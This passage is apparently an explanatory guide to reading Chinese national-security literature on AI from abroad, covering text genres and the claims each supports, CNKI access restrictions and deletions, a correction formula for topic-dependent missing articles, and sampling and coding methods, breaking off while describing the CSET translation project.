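# How to read Chinese security literature on AI from outside China

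## What Chinese security writing on AI consists of and what it can show

Chinese security writing on AI consists of published texts in which Chinese officials, military researchers, think-tank analysts and academics treat artificial intelligence as a matter of national security. It ranges from speeches by Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, to journal articles co-written by professors and master's students. Governments, companies and researchers abroad read it to learn what dangers people in China see in AI, what they hope to gain from it and what the state may do next. Most of it is in Chinese, and its central word, anquan (安全), can mean either "safety" or "security".

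Chinese security writing on AI varies enough that two texts from September 2026, each read alone, would give quite different impressions of Chinese thinking. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six risks from AI in an article in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese finance site, reproduces them as threats to political security, stronger cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign monopoly over the technology, disruption of social governance, and a change in the nature of war. None of the six headings names AI escaping human control. A report on advanced AI from the same month, linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the regulator for the internet and AI), discusses a catastrophic loss of control, along with attacks on energy, transport and health systems. Sacks, a fellow of the New America think tank, writes in the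 opinion article *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that one could easily mistake that report for an American or European safety memo.

### The Comprehensive National Security Concept

Much of this writing uses the framework of the Comprehensive National Security Concept (also translated as the "overall national security outlook"), which Xi set out on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. In this doctrine, the people's security is the purpose; political security, above all the Party's own rule, is the foundation; economic security is the base; military, cultural and social security are the guarantees; and international security is the support. The list of fields has since grown, and the South China Morning Post's *National security studies are going mainstream in China* counted 16, including food, nuclear materials, finance and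 cybersecurity. Blanchette's *Ideological Security as National Security* contrasts China with democracies, where there has been no concerted political discussion of how far the idea of national security should stretch. The doctrine is so broad that almost any effect of AI counts as a security matter, including its effects on jobs, rumours and missiles.

The doctrine also led to new institutions, which need to publish papers. In April 2021 the Party's Propaganda Department approved a research centre on the doctrine, with its secretariat at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, notes that Yuan Peng then led CICIR and advised the Party on foreign policy. In a 2022 article that CSIS translated, Yuan wrote that the centre was meant to be a "theoretical highland", a "propaganda battlefront" and a "talent base".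 He also reported that CICIR had founded a bimonthly journal, *National Security Research*, and could now train doctoral students in national security. The South China Morning Post found that more than a dozen universities had also opened national security departments within about five years of the discipline's introduction in 2018, and that the one at Fudan University in Shanghai concentrates on AI and cryptography. Zhu Feng, who oversees the programme at Nanjing University, told the newspaper that the field lacked real experts.

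Scholars who write about AI as a security problem now have journals, degree programmes and jobs open to them that barely existed a decade ago. An increase in such articles would therefore be weak evidence of growing alarm.

### The kinds of text

The top leaders speak about AI rarely and briefly. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, held a study session on AI, where Xi spoke after a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a readout, which is an official summary, not a transcript. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is the English version. Most of the readout concerns chips, basic research, data and self-reliance. Towards the end Xi speaks of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asks for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency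 response. Xinhua did not report Zheng's suggestions or what the members said in discussion, and the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* had no fuller public account to work from. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, still counted the readout among the "precious few" direct statements by Xi on AI. Xinhua's editors write primarily for officials, who read it to learn their superiors' priorities, and they have strong reasons to present the leadership as united.

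Speeches to foreign guests serve a different purpose. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked how humans can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports these questions but no answers to them.

The Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issue documents to tell ministries and provinces what to work on. Drafting offices write these documents, which carry the authority of the issuing body rather than a named author. One example is the "AI Plus" blueprint, which the State Council issued in 2025. It covers six fields of application, starting with science and industry. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy and government,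 with no single funding programme behind it. Such documents often lack detail. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, an essay on what outsiders can learn from open sources, gives the example of the Party's goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century. Outsiders cannot tell whether this means modern equipment, victory over the United States in a regional war, or global reach, and senior officials may not know either. The bureaucracy works out the content later. The essay adds that Party documents also serve as publicity, since the leadership wants to be seen to deliver results.

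Regulations bind companies, and technical standards turn broad duties into tests and procedures. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, require products for the public to uphold core socialist values, and Sacks explains that providers must register their algorithms with the regulator before launch. Other documents give non-binding guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines one of these, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, which writes many of the country's AI standards, and the national computer emergency centre released the framework in September 2025. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration. Research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. The companies presumably wanted standards they could meet.

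Sheehan and Singer also ask whom the framework addresses, because a text for foreign diplomats should be read differently from one for Chinese engineers. The framework has an official English translation and refers to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests a foreign audience. But it was released during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though a United Nations meeting was only a week away, and standards followed its first version. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it is mainly for domestic use.

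White papers come from research institutes that belong to ministries or advise them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under the industry ministry, wrote one on AI-generated content. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers comment on it and three other translated texts. Arcesati describes it as an optimistic survey of applications, from media to health care, followed by a discussion of risks. Creemers sees in it a common habit of experts close to the state, who explain a new technology, weigh its benefits and dangers, then say what the authorities should do. An institute that writes this way is showing its ministry that it is useful, so it is unlikely to conclude that the ministry's industry should stop growing.

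Academic journal articles are far more numerous and far more mixed. One text in the same set, by Huang Rihan, a professor in a school of journalism, and Yao Haolong, then a master's student, appeared in the *Journal of International Security Studies*. It argues that ChatGPT will help the United States keep its dominance and divide the world into AI "haves and have-nots", and proposes that China build regional organisations to share large models and training data with other countries. Authors like these write for editors, colleagues and promotion committees, sometimes hoping that an official will notice, and the state is not committed to their proposal.

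Military texts include books, journal articles and teaching material from the armed forces' academies. Their main readers are officers and planners. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences have argued that AI in American nuclear decision-making could speed up choices in a crisis and leave rivals less time to react, according to *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times investigation. The Asan Forum essay describes how the navy, air force and army each stress missions that justify a larger share of the budget, and a well-described American threat helps any such case.

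Press commentary is the loosest category. In November 2026 Fu Xiaoqiang, now president of CICIR, wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Party officials. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he warned of technology developing faster than institutions and proposed a national AI-based network that would pool information from different state bodies to detect risks. Hoje Macau also describes CICIR as a centre with links to the Chinese secret services, which would presumably have a part in such a network. Newspapers also publish the views of people with quite different interests. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) quotes Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, on the danger of fixing weaknesses only after release. He may well be right, but his company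 stands to gain if readers agree.

The outlet matters as much as the genre. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) reports that readers generally treat articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, as political guidelines. They don't treat an interview in *Global Times* that way. Chen's article on the six risks is formally a magazine piece, but he signed it as a serving minister.

### Four claims a text can support

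A reader who quotes one of these texts is usually making one of four claims, and the difference often disappears in the phrase "China believes". From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. This author thinks X.
2. X may be said in public.
3. This institution holds X.
4. X guides policy.

The "strongest" claim is the one that covers the most of the Chinese system. The claims do not imply one another, since an official can draft an institution's position without believing it.

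In an invented example, an associate professor at a provincial university writes in a security journal, "Highly capable AI may escape human control and endanger national security."

A reader needs the whole article before attributing a view in it to the scholar who wrote it. She may be summarising a foreign debate, or stating a view that she goes on to reject. If she asserts the view in her own voice, and also did so in earlier work where it didn't particularly help her career, it is reasonably safe to attribute it to her. The reader still can't know what she privately thinks, so "argues" is a better verb than "believes".

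Her article is some evidence that the idea may be voiced in public, because editors in a controlled press let it through. But it shows only that one journal allowed it once. Evidence that the idea is generally permitted would have to include articles by other authors, in other outlets and over some length of time, and a check that those articles remained available. The permission may also be limited, since editors might accept the sentence as a remark about American laboratories but reject it as a remark about a Chinese one.

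Showing that an institution holds a view takes a document it issues as its own, or a statement by its head in that capacity. The university's name under the title is not enough. There is institutional evidence for a view close to the invented sentence. An appendix to Framework 2.0 calls for humans to keep final decision-making authority over AI systems, and the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. China's leadership has since adopted the position. Xi told Donald Trump on 19 November 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported from Xinhua. Premier Li Qiang said much the same at the 2026 internet conference in Wuzhen, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). This does not show that the invented professor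 had any influence, since she may only have been repeating a view that was already circulating.

To show that the view guides policy, a reader has to find something that officials or companies do differently because of it, such as a mandatory test, a budget, or a product that the regulator held back. A statement such as a speech in Shenzhen is not enough on its own, however senior the speaker. Such evidence is easy to find for control of political content, since companies must satisfy the regulator on it before a public launch. Loss of control is harder to judge. Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that political content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and that talk of safety had until then been mostly symbolic, but they saw a way this could change. Four months after the first framework came out in 2024, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out,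 and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. A binding standard on shutdown mechanisms, with inspections, would be good evidence that fear of losing control guides policy.

### Why outsiders depend on texts

Foreign analysts rely on published writing more than they would like because other evidence is hard to get. The Asan Forum essay divides the open evidence on China's aims into what the Chinese say, what they build and how they behave, and for AI the last two are hard to observe. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the instructions that a regulator gives a laboratory. The essay warned in the late 2010s that rivalry with the United States might cut access to books, periodicals and Chinese interlocutors and might curtail academic exchanges. The pandemic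 then closed the border to most visitors for nearly three years. Official suspicion has also made frank interviews harder. A Chinese government source complained to the South China Morning Post that many officials were unaware of the espionage risk when they dealt with foreigners. Archives offer little on decisions this recent. Even the published record is incomplete for readers abroad, because CNKI, China's largest database of journals and theses, does not show them everything.

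Outside researchers still have some access. Sacks visited in the summer of 2026 and heard from technology companies that they were anxious about complying with new rules on companion chatbots, which official texts would not mention. But large studies still rely mostly on documents. The New York Times investigation used interviews and more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers. RAND's *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, a 2026 study of AI in policing, draws on planning documents and on professional journals from the police, the paramilitary forces and the Ministry of State Security. Its researchers chose texts for their relevance, a method called purposive selection, so the study can show how security professionals explain AI to one another but not how common a given opinion is among them.

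Many readers never see the original text, only reports that emphasize different parts of it. Of the reports on Chen's September article, Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) highlighted the threat to the political regime. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), in the state-published, English-language China Daily, led with his call for a system to prevent and control AI risks so that the technology can develop in an orderly way. Both reports are fair to the article, but neither can substitute for reading it.

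Relying on texts encourages two opposite errors. Some readers take every text for state policy, and so treat Huang and Yao's proposal for regional organisations as Beijing's plan for the developing world. Arcesati, who knows the material, treats the same proposal as a hint about the role China might play. Other readers dismiss every text as propaganda. Sacks often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China cares only about protecting the Party, and she notes that people use this argument to block new safeguards in the United States. She agrees that Party control is central to Chinese regulation and cites Chen's article as proof. But she objects that the argument leaves out the Wuhan taxi drivers' protests against driverless cars that caught the leadership's attention, court rulings in favour of workers who lost their jobs to AI, and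 the September report on catastrophic risks.

Both mistakes come from deciding what a text is worth before asking who wrote it and for whom. Propaganda is also informative, at least about what the Party wants its audience to think. According to the Asan Forum essay, a uniformed officer's talk of escalation in a television debate does not necessarily mean escalation will follow, but ignoring him would mean missing a clue about actions that people in China are discussing. That clue then needs to be confirmed from another source.

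## Collecting texts from CNKI and allowing for what is missing

Analysts abroad find most Chinese academic articles on AI and security in one database, China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI). Tsinghua University founded it in the late 1990s, and the company Tongfang Knowledge Network runs it. Foreign readers usually reach it through a university library's subscription. Before they count or compare articles, they need to know which parts of the database they can open from outside China and how those texts may differ from the rest.

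### What CNKI holds

The core of CNKI is a journal database, China Academic Journals. East View distributes CNKI in North America and Britain, and its sales description, *China Academic Journals* (2025), lists more than 60 million full-text articles from over 10,000 journals, starting in 1994. East View also claims that the database covers 99.9% of the academic journals published in mainland China. Independent estimates are lower. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) and Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here's why* both say more than 90%.

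CNKI also sells databases of theses, conference papers, newspapers, statistical yearbooks, patents, legal materials and technical standards. It has over 1,600 institutional customers in 60 countries and regions outside China, according to *Digital Publishing and the New Academic Ecosystem*, a scholarly article on the company's disputes.

Few of these customers buy everything, and the gaps can matter for research on AI. CNKI divides its journals into ten lettered series, including G (politics, military affairs and law) and I (electronics and information science). A security scholar's article on AI escaping human control would normally be in G and an engineer's in I. The University of California subscribes to series F, G, H and J of the thesis database, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the library service that buys for the university. If the letters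 mean the same for theses as for journals, a student at Berkeley can open a Chinese law student's thesis on AI risk but not a computer science student's.

### How foreign access narrowed and returned

Two Chinese regulators opened cases against CNKI in 2022. The State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, began an investigation in May and fined the company more than $12 million for its exclusive deals with journals and universities. The Cyberspace Administration began a cybersecurity review and, Semafor reports, accused CNKI of exposing sensitive information about major projects, scientific achievements and technological trends. The two cases created different problems for foreign readers, though they are easy to confuse.

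The cybersecurity review eventually affected theses, conference papers and statistics. CNKI's operator notified foreign customers of the suspension on 17 March 2023, Han reported in the South China Morning Post. From 1 April, users of the German library service CrossAsia lost access to theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national population census (CrossAsia, 2023). Four librarians' associations protested in the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), which also listed patents among the suspended content. They objected in particular that CNKI had cut off material that libraries had already paid to own permanently. The main journal database stayed open, so Ithaka S+R judged the restrictions manageable in *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*.

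CNKI told customers only that the law required it to carry out assessments. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported another cause, that American think-tank reports drawing on open Chinese sources had alarmed Beijing. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* names the two think tanks as CSET and the Center for a New American Security, and adds that some of their research dealt with the Chinese military's use of AI. CSET acknowledged that it was among those mentioned because of its use of CNKI and called the loss of access dismaying.

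The Wall Street Journal's account is plausible as part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the cybersecurity review was under way in 2022 and rules on exporting data took effect that September. The general tightening and the particular grievance could both have influenced which products CNKI cut off. If the grievance was real, it is awkward for anyone who studies AI and security, because Chinese officials had noticed foreigners reading about that subject.

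The cyberspace regulator fined CNKI 50 million yuan in September 2023. Access then returned in stages. CDL reported that statistical yearbooks reopened in mid-March 2024, the census on 20 March and theses by April. East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024) also listed conference proceedings, legal materials and technical standards as restored, but not patents. Subscribers to the Academic Reference package could still see only abstracts of theses in seven series, including G and I.

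The Hamburg historian Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, sees the episode as typical of a new condition he calls "post-access". Foreign researchers can still obtain a great deal, but by a permission that someone can withdraw and restore without explanation. For a year, nobody outside China could say whether the theses would come back. They did, which counts against the simplest fear of 2023, that China was sealing off its scholarship.

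The antitrust case raised questions about whether CNKI had the right to distribute some journal articles, and CNKI took those articles down while it reviewed the copyright. In April 2024, CDL described this as a separate problem from the suspension and said that most journal content was unaffected. But users could no longer search for or download the removed articles. In 2023, the librarians had asked CNKI to stop deleting the index records of removed articles, so that researchers could at least learn that an article existed. Without a record, a reader has no reason to ask a colleague for the article or note its absence.

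### What opens abroad in late 2026

A researcher whose library subscribes can now search and open most of the journals, as well as the theses, proceedings, yearbooks and census data that CNKI suspended in 2023. It is harder to say how much is still missing. *Understanding China's Politics, Policies, and Society* (Harold, Jost and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a RAND conference, reports that foreign experts can no longer reach "many" Chinese scholarly and policy journals from outside the country, but the published summary gives no titles or number.

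This need not contradict the librarians in California. If, hypothetically, 300 of the 10,000 journals were closed to foreign readers, that would be only 3% of the total but still many journals for the people who needed them. Access may also have worsened since 2024. Messingschlager argues in China Observers' *When the Evidence Base on China Becomes a Policy Risk* that China still publishes large amounts of scholarship and policy, but that the limits on what foreign readers can get shift.

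A researcher therefore has to test the account he or she will use. One way is to pick the journals that matter for the project, find the contents page of a recent issue of each on the journal's website or in print, and look up every article on CNKI from abroad. This takes an afternoon for twenty journals. A library catalogue is a poor substitute, because CNKI does not supply its holdings data to Ex Libris, whose software many libraries use. Ex Libris' *CNKI China National Knowledge Infrastructure* says the company can't maintain its CNKI lists through its normal process and will remove collections with broken links when customers report them.

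Official websites have become less reliable from abroad too. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the sites of the Central Party School and three ministries did not open from many foreign locations. It also cites a February study that found more than half of Chinese government websites unreachable from overseas. About 10% appeared to block foreign visitors deliberately, and another 40% timed out, which the researchers attributed largely to bottlenecks and limits on cross-border traffic. Li writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Communist Party, and the commentators she quotes on Beijing's motives are guessing, but the technical claim is easy to check by loading the same address from inside and outside China.

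Researchers can get around some of these barriers. The China Project describes some who use a virtual private network to appear to be in China, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao who sell restricted files. Other researchers ask friends in China to send them documents, which leaves the friends with most of the risk. China broadened its counter-espionage law in July 2023, and Victor Shih, a political scientist in San Diego, told The China Project that the wording was now vague enough to cover publicly available information. An article about AI is rarely important enough to justify asking a Chinese colleague to take that risk.

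### How the visible texts differ from the rest

Even a researcher with full access to CNKI would not see a representative sample of what Chinese specialists think about AI. Several factors bias the sample, not all in the same direction.

The best-documented case of deletion concerns law journals from the 1950s. According to Smith, a China scholar at the Australian National University, the historian Glenn Tiffert compared his paper copies of *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science* with the digital versions his library paid for, and found that 63 articles were missing from three years of issues. These made up a little over 8% of the articles and 11% of the pages, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, so the missing articles were longer than average. Many had been lead articles.

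Chinese lawyers had argued in these journals about judicial independence and the presumption of innocence before a political campaign targeted those who defended such ideas. The deletions removed most of one side of that debate. A reader who counted articles would barely have noticed a loss of 8%, but one who wanted to know what Chinese lawyers thought about judicial independence would have got the wrong answer.

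Users had almost no way to notice the deletions. The online contents pages showed no gaps. One of the two platforms that carried the journals kept the original page numbers, so a careful reader could have spotted a jump, but the other had no page numbers. Comparing the platforms would not have helped, because they lacked the same 63 articles, as beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base* relays from JSTOR Daily. Comparison with the paper copies exposed the deletions. Tiffert then checked other journals and found that 87% of the pages of *Studies in Law* for 1978 and 1979 were missing online.

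These are old journals in another field, so the 8% figure can't be used to estimate how many articles on AI are missing. But Tiffert showed that censors have deleted articles because of their viewpoint from databases that foreign libraries buy. The censorship also extends beyond history. Jotwell notes that Xi Jinping's 2001 doctoral dissertation has disappeared from databases.

Many papers disappear from CNKI for reasons other than censorship. After a professor named Zhao won a copyright case against CNKI and more than 700,000 yuan in compensation, the company removed all references to his papers, Library Learning Space reports. In July 2026 CNKI began to take down papers that list AI systems such as DeepSeek as authors, according to MLex's *China's largest academic database bars AI authors, igniting debate over copyright* (2026). Some of those papers may well be about AI, so repeating an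 old search on the subject could return fewer articles for a reason unrelated to politics. An analyst who finds an article gone should record that it is missing and look for the cause before describing it as censored.

Some texts never enter CNKI. The Chinese armed forces publish certain journals for circulation only inside the military, and officials receive internal reports (neican) that no public database contains. East View's figure of 99.9% excludes both. CSET's study of 59 military articles on AI, for example, could draw only on journals available to outsiders. The restricted texts may be franker about weak equipment or poor data. But a staff officer writing for a superior has reasons to please, and nobody abroad has read enough of this material to say whether it is more honest overall, or more worried about AI, than the public texts.

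Authors also censor themselves before they submit. Messingschlager (2026), in *Hinter dem Einwegspiegel*, a German working paper, explains how vague secrecy and security laws produce this without any ban. Universities, archives and individuals can't know what an official might later call sensitive, so they guess cautiously. Harold and Jost's conference proceedings similarly report that Chinese interlocutors have become much less willing to depart from the official line. Someone writing about military AI can safely describe the failures of an American system, but describing those of a Chinese one is a risk with little reward. The published literature will therefore probably make its authors look more worried about foreign AI, compared with China's own, than they are in private, and no search of the archive can recover what they left out.

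Messingschlager cites survey research by Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex, who found that visa refusals, intimidation and similar experiences were "rare but real" among foreign China scholars and could subtly change what they chose to study. So a gap in the foreign literature on Chinese military AI is weak evidence of a gap in Chinese writing.

State funders announce topics they want researched, and academics apply for the money. When a call mentions AI and national security, articles on the subject appear a year or two later, so the call inflates the count just as the new journals and degree programmes in national security do. CNKI lets users search and group articles by fund, so a researcher can report funded and unfunded articles separately. If only funded articles increase, growing private concern is a poor explanation for the rise.

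East View counts more than 8,400 Chinese academic journals, of which nearly 2,000 are "core" journals, the label that Chinese indexes give to the better ones. Much of the rest exists because academics need publications for promotion and students need them to graduate. Master's theses add many more texts, often with an opening chapter that restates official policy and the same few foreign authors. Fifty theses that repeat one sentence about AI risk are therefore little more evidence of a widely held opinion than a single thesis.

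However, leaving out everything below core status can exclude useful sources. Hermann Aubié, a researcher in Finland, told Times Higher Education that CNKI may be the only place to find good scholars at obscure provincial universities. A 2013 master's thesis was a crucial source for Indian scientists who wrote on the origins of COVID-19. From April 2023, foreign users could not download it. It makes sense to keep the lower-grade texts but count them separately.

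Searching CNKI for shikong (失控), the usual Chinese term for loss of control, will miss articles that express the idea only in other words, such as by saying that machines may "depart from human command" or that people must keep the final decision. It will also return articles about ordinary malfunctions. CNKI's cross-language search accepts English, but the software chooses the Chinese term, and the researcher may never learn which synonyms it left out.

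### Official documents and vanishing links

Plans, notices and regulations are mostly published on government websites, but some may be removed later and others may never be posted. Vincent Brussee, a researcher at Leiden University, collected around 310,000 documents from more than 80 official sites between 2021 and 2023. When he later tested a sample of over 4,000 links from 2021, only about 80% still worked after two years. Messingschlager cites this figure as an example of missing evidence.

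Most of the other 20% was not lost to censorship. About half of the dead links led to sites that failed to load during the test. Most of the rest had broken because officials rebuilt a website and didn't carry the old pages over. Deliberate removal accounted for about 2% of all links, and part of that was routine, such as clearing out expired notices. An analyst still loses these documents, but the loss has less to do with their content than it would if they had been censored.

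Officials are also less likely to publish security documents in the first place. Brussee looked for documents that other documents cite by title but that no official site carries. Policies close to citizens' daily lives, such as those on education and the environment, were usually public. Policies on security, strategy, the Party itself, and science and technology were more often missing, and AI policy falls under both security and technology. The government never released its five-year plan for science, technology and innovation for 2021 to 2025, although local documents refer to it.

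He also used the serial numbers on State Council documents. If numbers 5 and 7 are public and number 6 isn't, someone has withheld number 6. By this method, the public share of the State Council's highest-level documents fell from 88% in 2018 to 54.5% in 2022. So a fall in published documents on AI security could mean that officials are doing less or publishing less of what they do. A reader can use the serial numbers to estimate how much of the fall unpublished documents could explain.

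### Missing not at random

Whether missing texts mislead depends on why they are missing. If a server fault deletes a random tenth of a database, the remaining articles have about the same mix of opinions. If CNKI withdraws twelve journals over copyright, the mix may change, but the analyst can find out which journals have gone and report results journal by journal. Correction is difficult when an article's chance of being absent depends on what it argues, because the evidence needed for the correction is in the missing articles. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

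Messingschlager describes "patterned missingness" in evidence on China in general. He traces it to secrecy law, rules on sending data abroad, and the state's power over platforms like CNKI. Besides the databases, he points to court decisions that officials deleted from a public website and to the youth unemployment rate, which the statistics bureau stopped publishing in August 2023. The bureau resumed the series in early 2024 with students excluded. He advises recording such changes as evidence in themselves without inferring intent too quickly, a caution that Brussee's dead links support.

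Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese journals published 1,000 articles on AI and security over some period, and that 200 of them (20%) discuss loss of control. Only half of those 200 can be opened from abroad, because editors, censors or the platform have been wary of the topic, while 90% of the other 800 can. A foreign reader therefore sees 100 articles on loss of control and 720 on other matters. The observed share is 100 out of 820, or 12.2%, which is almost eight percentage points too low even though the reader counted correctly.

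The correction needs one further number, the relative visibility of the theme. Call it k. It is the fraction of articles on the theme that open abroad, divided by the fraction of other articles that do. Here k is 0.5 divided by 0.9, or about 0.56. If p is the true share and q the observed share, then

q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = q / (q + (1 − q)k).

With q at 12.2% and k at 0.56, the formula gives the true share of 20%. In practice the reader knows q but has to estimate k, so the table shows the true share for an observed 12.2% at different values of k.

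| Relative visibility (k) | Meaning | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | The theme is easier to see than other topics | 8.5% |
| 1 | The theme is as visible as other topics | 12.2% |
| 0.8 | Slightly less visible | 14.8% |
| 0.56 | The invented example | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | Half as visible | 21.7% |
| 0.25 | A quarter as visible | 35.7% |

A reader who thinks that articles on loss of control are between half as visible as other articles and equally visible should report a range of 12.2% to 21.7%. The top row is included because k can exceed 1. Editors may prefer articles on a theme that leaders have endorsed, as Xi and Premier Li Qiang have endorsed human control of AI, and the visible share is then higher than the true share.

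The formula does not include the total amount of missing material. If only 5% of the articles on loss of control and 9% of the others could be opened abroad, the reader would see 10 and 72 articles, and the share would again be 12.2%. A database that lost nine-tenths of its articles evenly across topics would be safer for estimating this share than one that lost a few chosen articles. Reading more of the available articles does not help either, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share.

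Missing texts can also distort trends. Suppose the true share stays at 20% for five years while k falls from 1 to 0.5 because journals become more cautious. The observed share drops from 20% to 11.1%, which a foreign analyst could easily misread as fading Chinese interest in loss of control. Dividing by the total number of articles each year, the usual way to correct for a growing or shrinking database, does not fix this, because the share already includes that correction.

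Estimates of k have to come from outside the database. The most direct method is to compare paper volumes in a foreign library with the online version, as Tiffert did, and sort the missing articles by theme. For recent issues, contents pages on the journals' own websites can replace the paper volumes. Neither comparison captures articles that editors rejected or authors never wrote, so an analyst who relies on one should widen the range for k.

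### Drawing a sample

The arithmetic is useful only if the observed share comes from a systematically collected sample. Like RAND's purposive selection, quoting the most striking passages from whatever a search turned up can't show how common an argument is. The following steps are for readers who want to make claims about how common an argument is.

"What do Chinese scholars think about AI risk?" is too loose a question to sample for. A workable version would be "Of the articles on AI and national security that twenty named journals published from 2023 to 2025, how many assert in the author's own voice that AI may escape human control?" This wording specifies the period, the journals and what counts as a yes. An article that only summarises a foreign debate would not count as one.

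A search works best in two stages. The first should be broad, for example covering every article that mentions artificial intelligence (人工智能) with security (安全) or risk (风险), and its results define the population. A narrower list of terms then picks out the theme. For loss of control, the list might include 失控, 不可控 (uncontrollable), 脱离人类控制 (escape from human control), 超级智能 (superintelligence) and 对齐 (alignment). A good test of the list is how many it finds out of ten relevant articles the researcher already knows.

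The researcher can also estimate how many articles the list misses. In another invented case, the broad search returns 400 articles, and the narrow terms appear in 50 of them. The researcher reads those 50 and finds that 40 assert the theme. He then reads 100 articles chosen at random from the other 350 and finds 6 that assert it in different words. At that rate, the terms missed about 21 of the 350, so an estimated 61 of the 400 articles, or about 15%, assert the theme. Counting keyword hits alone would have given 12.5%, including the 10 articles that use the terms but don't assert the theme.

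Researchers should choose the journals before they start collecting, because those who choose as they go drift towards the journals that supplied good quotations. The list should include core journals and some provincial ones, with a written reason for each, and military journals if the question covers the armed forces. Each journal then needs the access test described above. A journal that can't be opened from abroad should stay on the list and appear in the results as missing. Replacing it with a similar one that does open would hide the bias that the study needs to report.

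The same argument often appears several times. According to East View, more than 3,300 journals put articles online three to six months before the printed issue, so one article can have two dates, sometimes in different years. Students turn thesis chapters into articles, and digests reprint pieces from other journals. A count of opinions needs only one version of each piece. Reprints are worth noting in a separate column, because a reprint means an editor thought the piece deserved a wider audience.

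If there are too many articles to code (read and record whether each fits the question), the researcher should number the whole list and let a random-number generator choose which to read. The first hundred results are not a random sample, since CNKI sorts by relevance, date, citations or downloads, and each of these favours a certain kind of article. Reading 200 out of 820 articles at random, with an observed share of 12.2%, leaves a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. The true share in the earlier example, 20%, lies outside that margin, so reporting the sampling error would not reveal the bias caused by missing articles.

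Two readers should code the articles using the same written rules, without seeing each other's answers until the end. Simple agreement overstates reliability when a theme is rare. Suppose two readers each mark 12 out of 100 articles as asserting loss of control, and 8 of these are the same. They agree on 92 articles, including the 84 that neither marked. But two readers who each marked 12 articles at random would agree on about 79. Cohen's kappa (unrelated to the k above) corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance, here 13 articles, by the maximum possible, 21. The result is 0.62, which is respectable but not excellent. Disagreements usually occur where the rules are vague, often over whether an author endorses a view or only reports it. After settling these cases, the readers should revise the rules and code a fresh batch.

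Messingschlager recommends preserving what one can and recording when and how one obtained it. For CNKI, this means saving the file and recording the exact search, the number of results, the date, and the country and subscription the researcher searched from. The list of results matters as much as the files, because CNKI has deleted articles' index records along with their text. Copyright may prevent a researcher from sharing the articles, but usually not from publishing a list of their titles.

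A saved list also gives a partial estimate of k when someone looks up the same titles again. In another invented example, a researcher saves 300 titles in January 2025, of which 60 discuss loss of control, and tries them all again in October 2026. If 45 of the 60 still open (75%) and 228 of the other 240 do (95%), the theme's relative visibility over that period is 0.79. The estimate doesn't account for articles that CNKI had removed before January 2025 or never received.

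## Using translation projects such as CSET and DigiChina

Most foreign readers of Chinese writing on AI rely on English translations instead of searching CNKI. The databases already have gaps, and translation narrows the selection further, because translators pick a few texts out of thousands for particular readers, often in Washington. Five projects are especially useful for AI, and they differ in what they choose and how much of each text they translate.

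### What the projects publish

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019. CSET says its translation manager, Ben Murphy, spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency before he joined. He translates some documents and edits the work of others, including outside firms. CSET usually translates whole documents. It numbers its files, and one from 27 July 2026 is t0693, so it has apparently translated close to 700.

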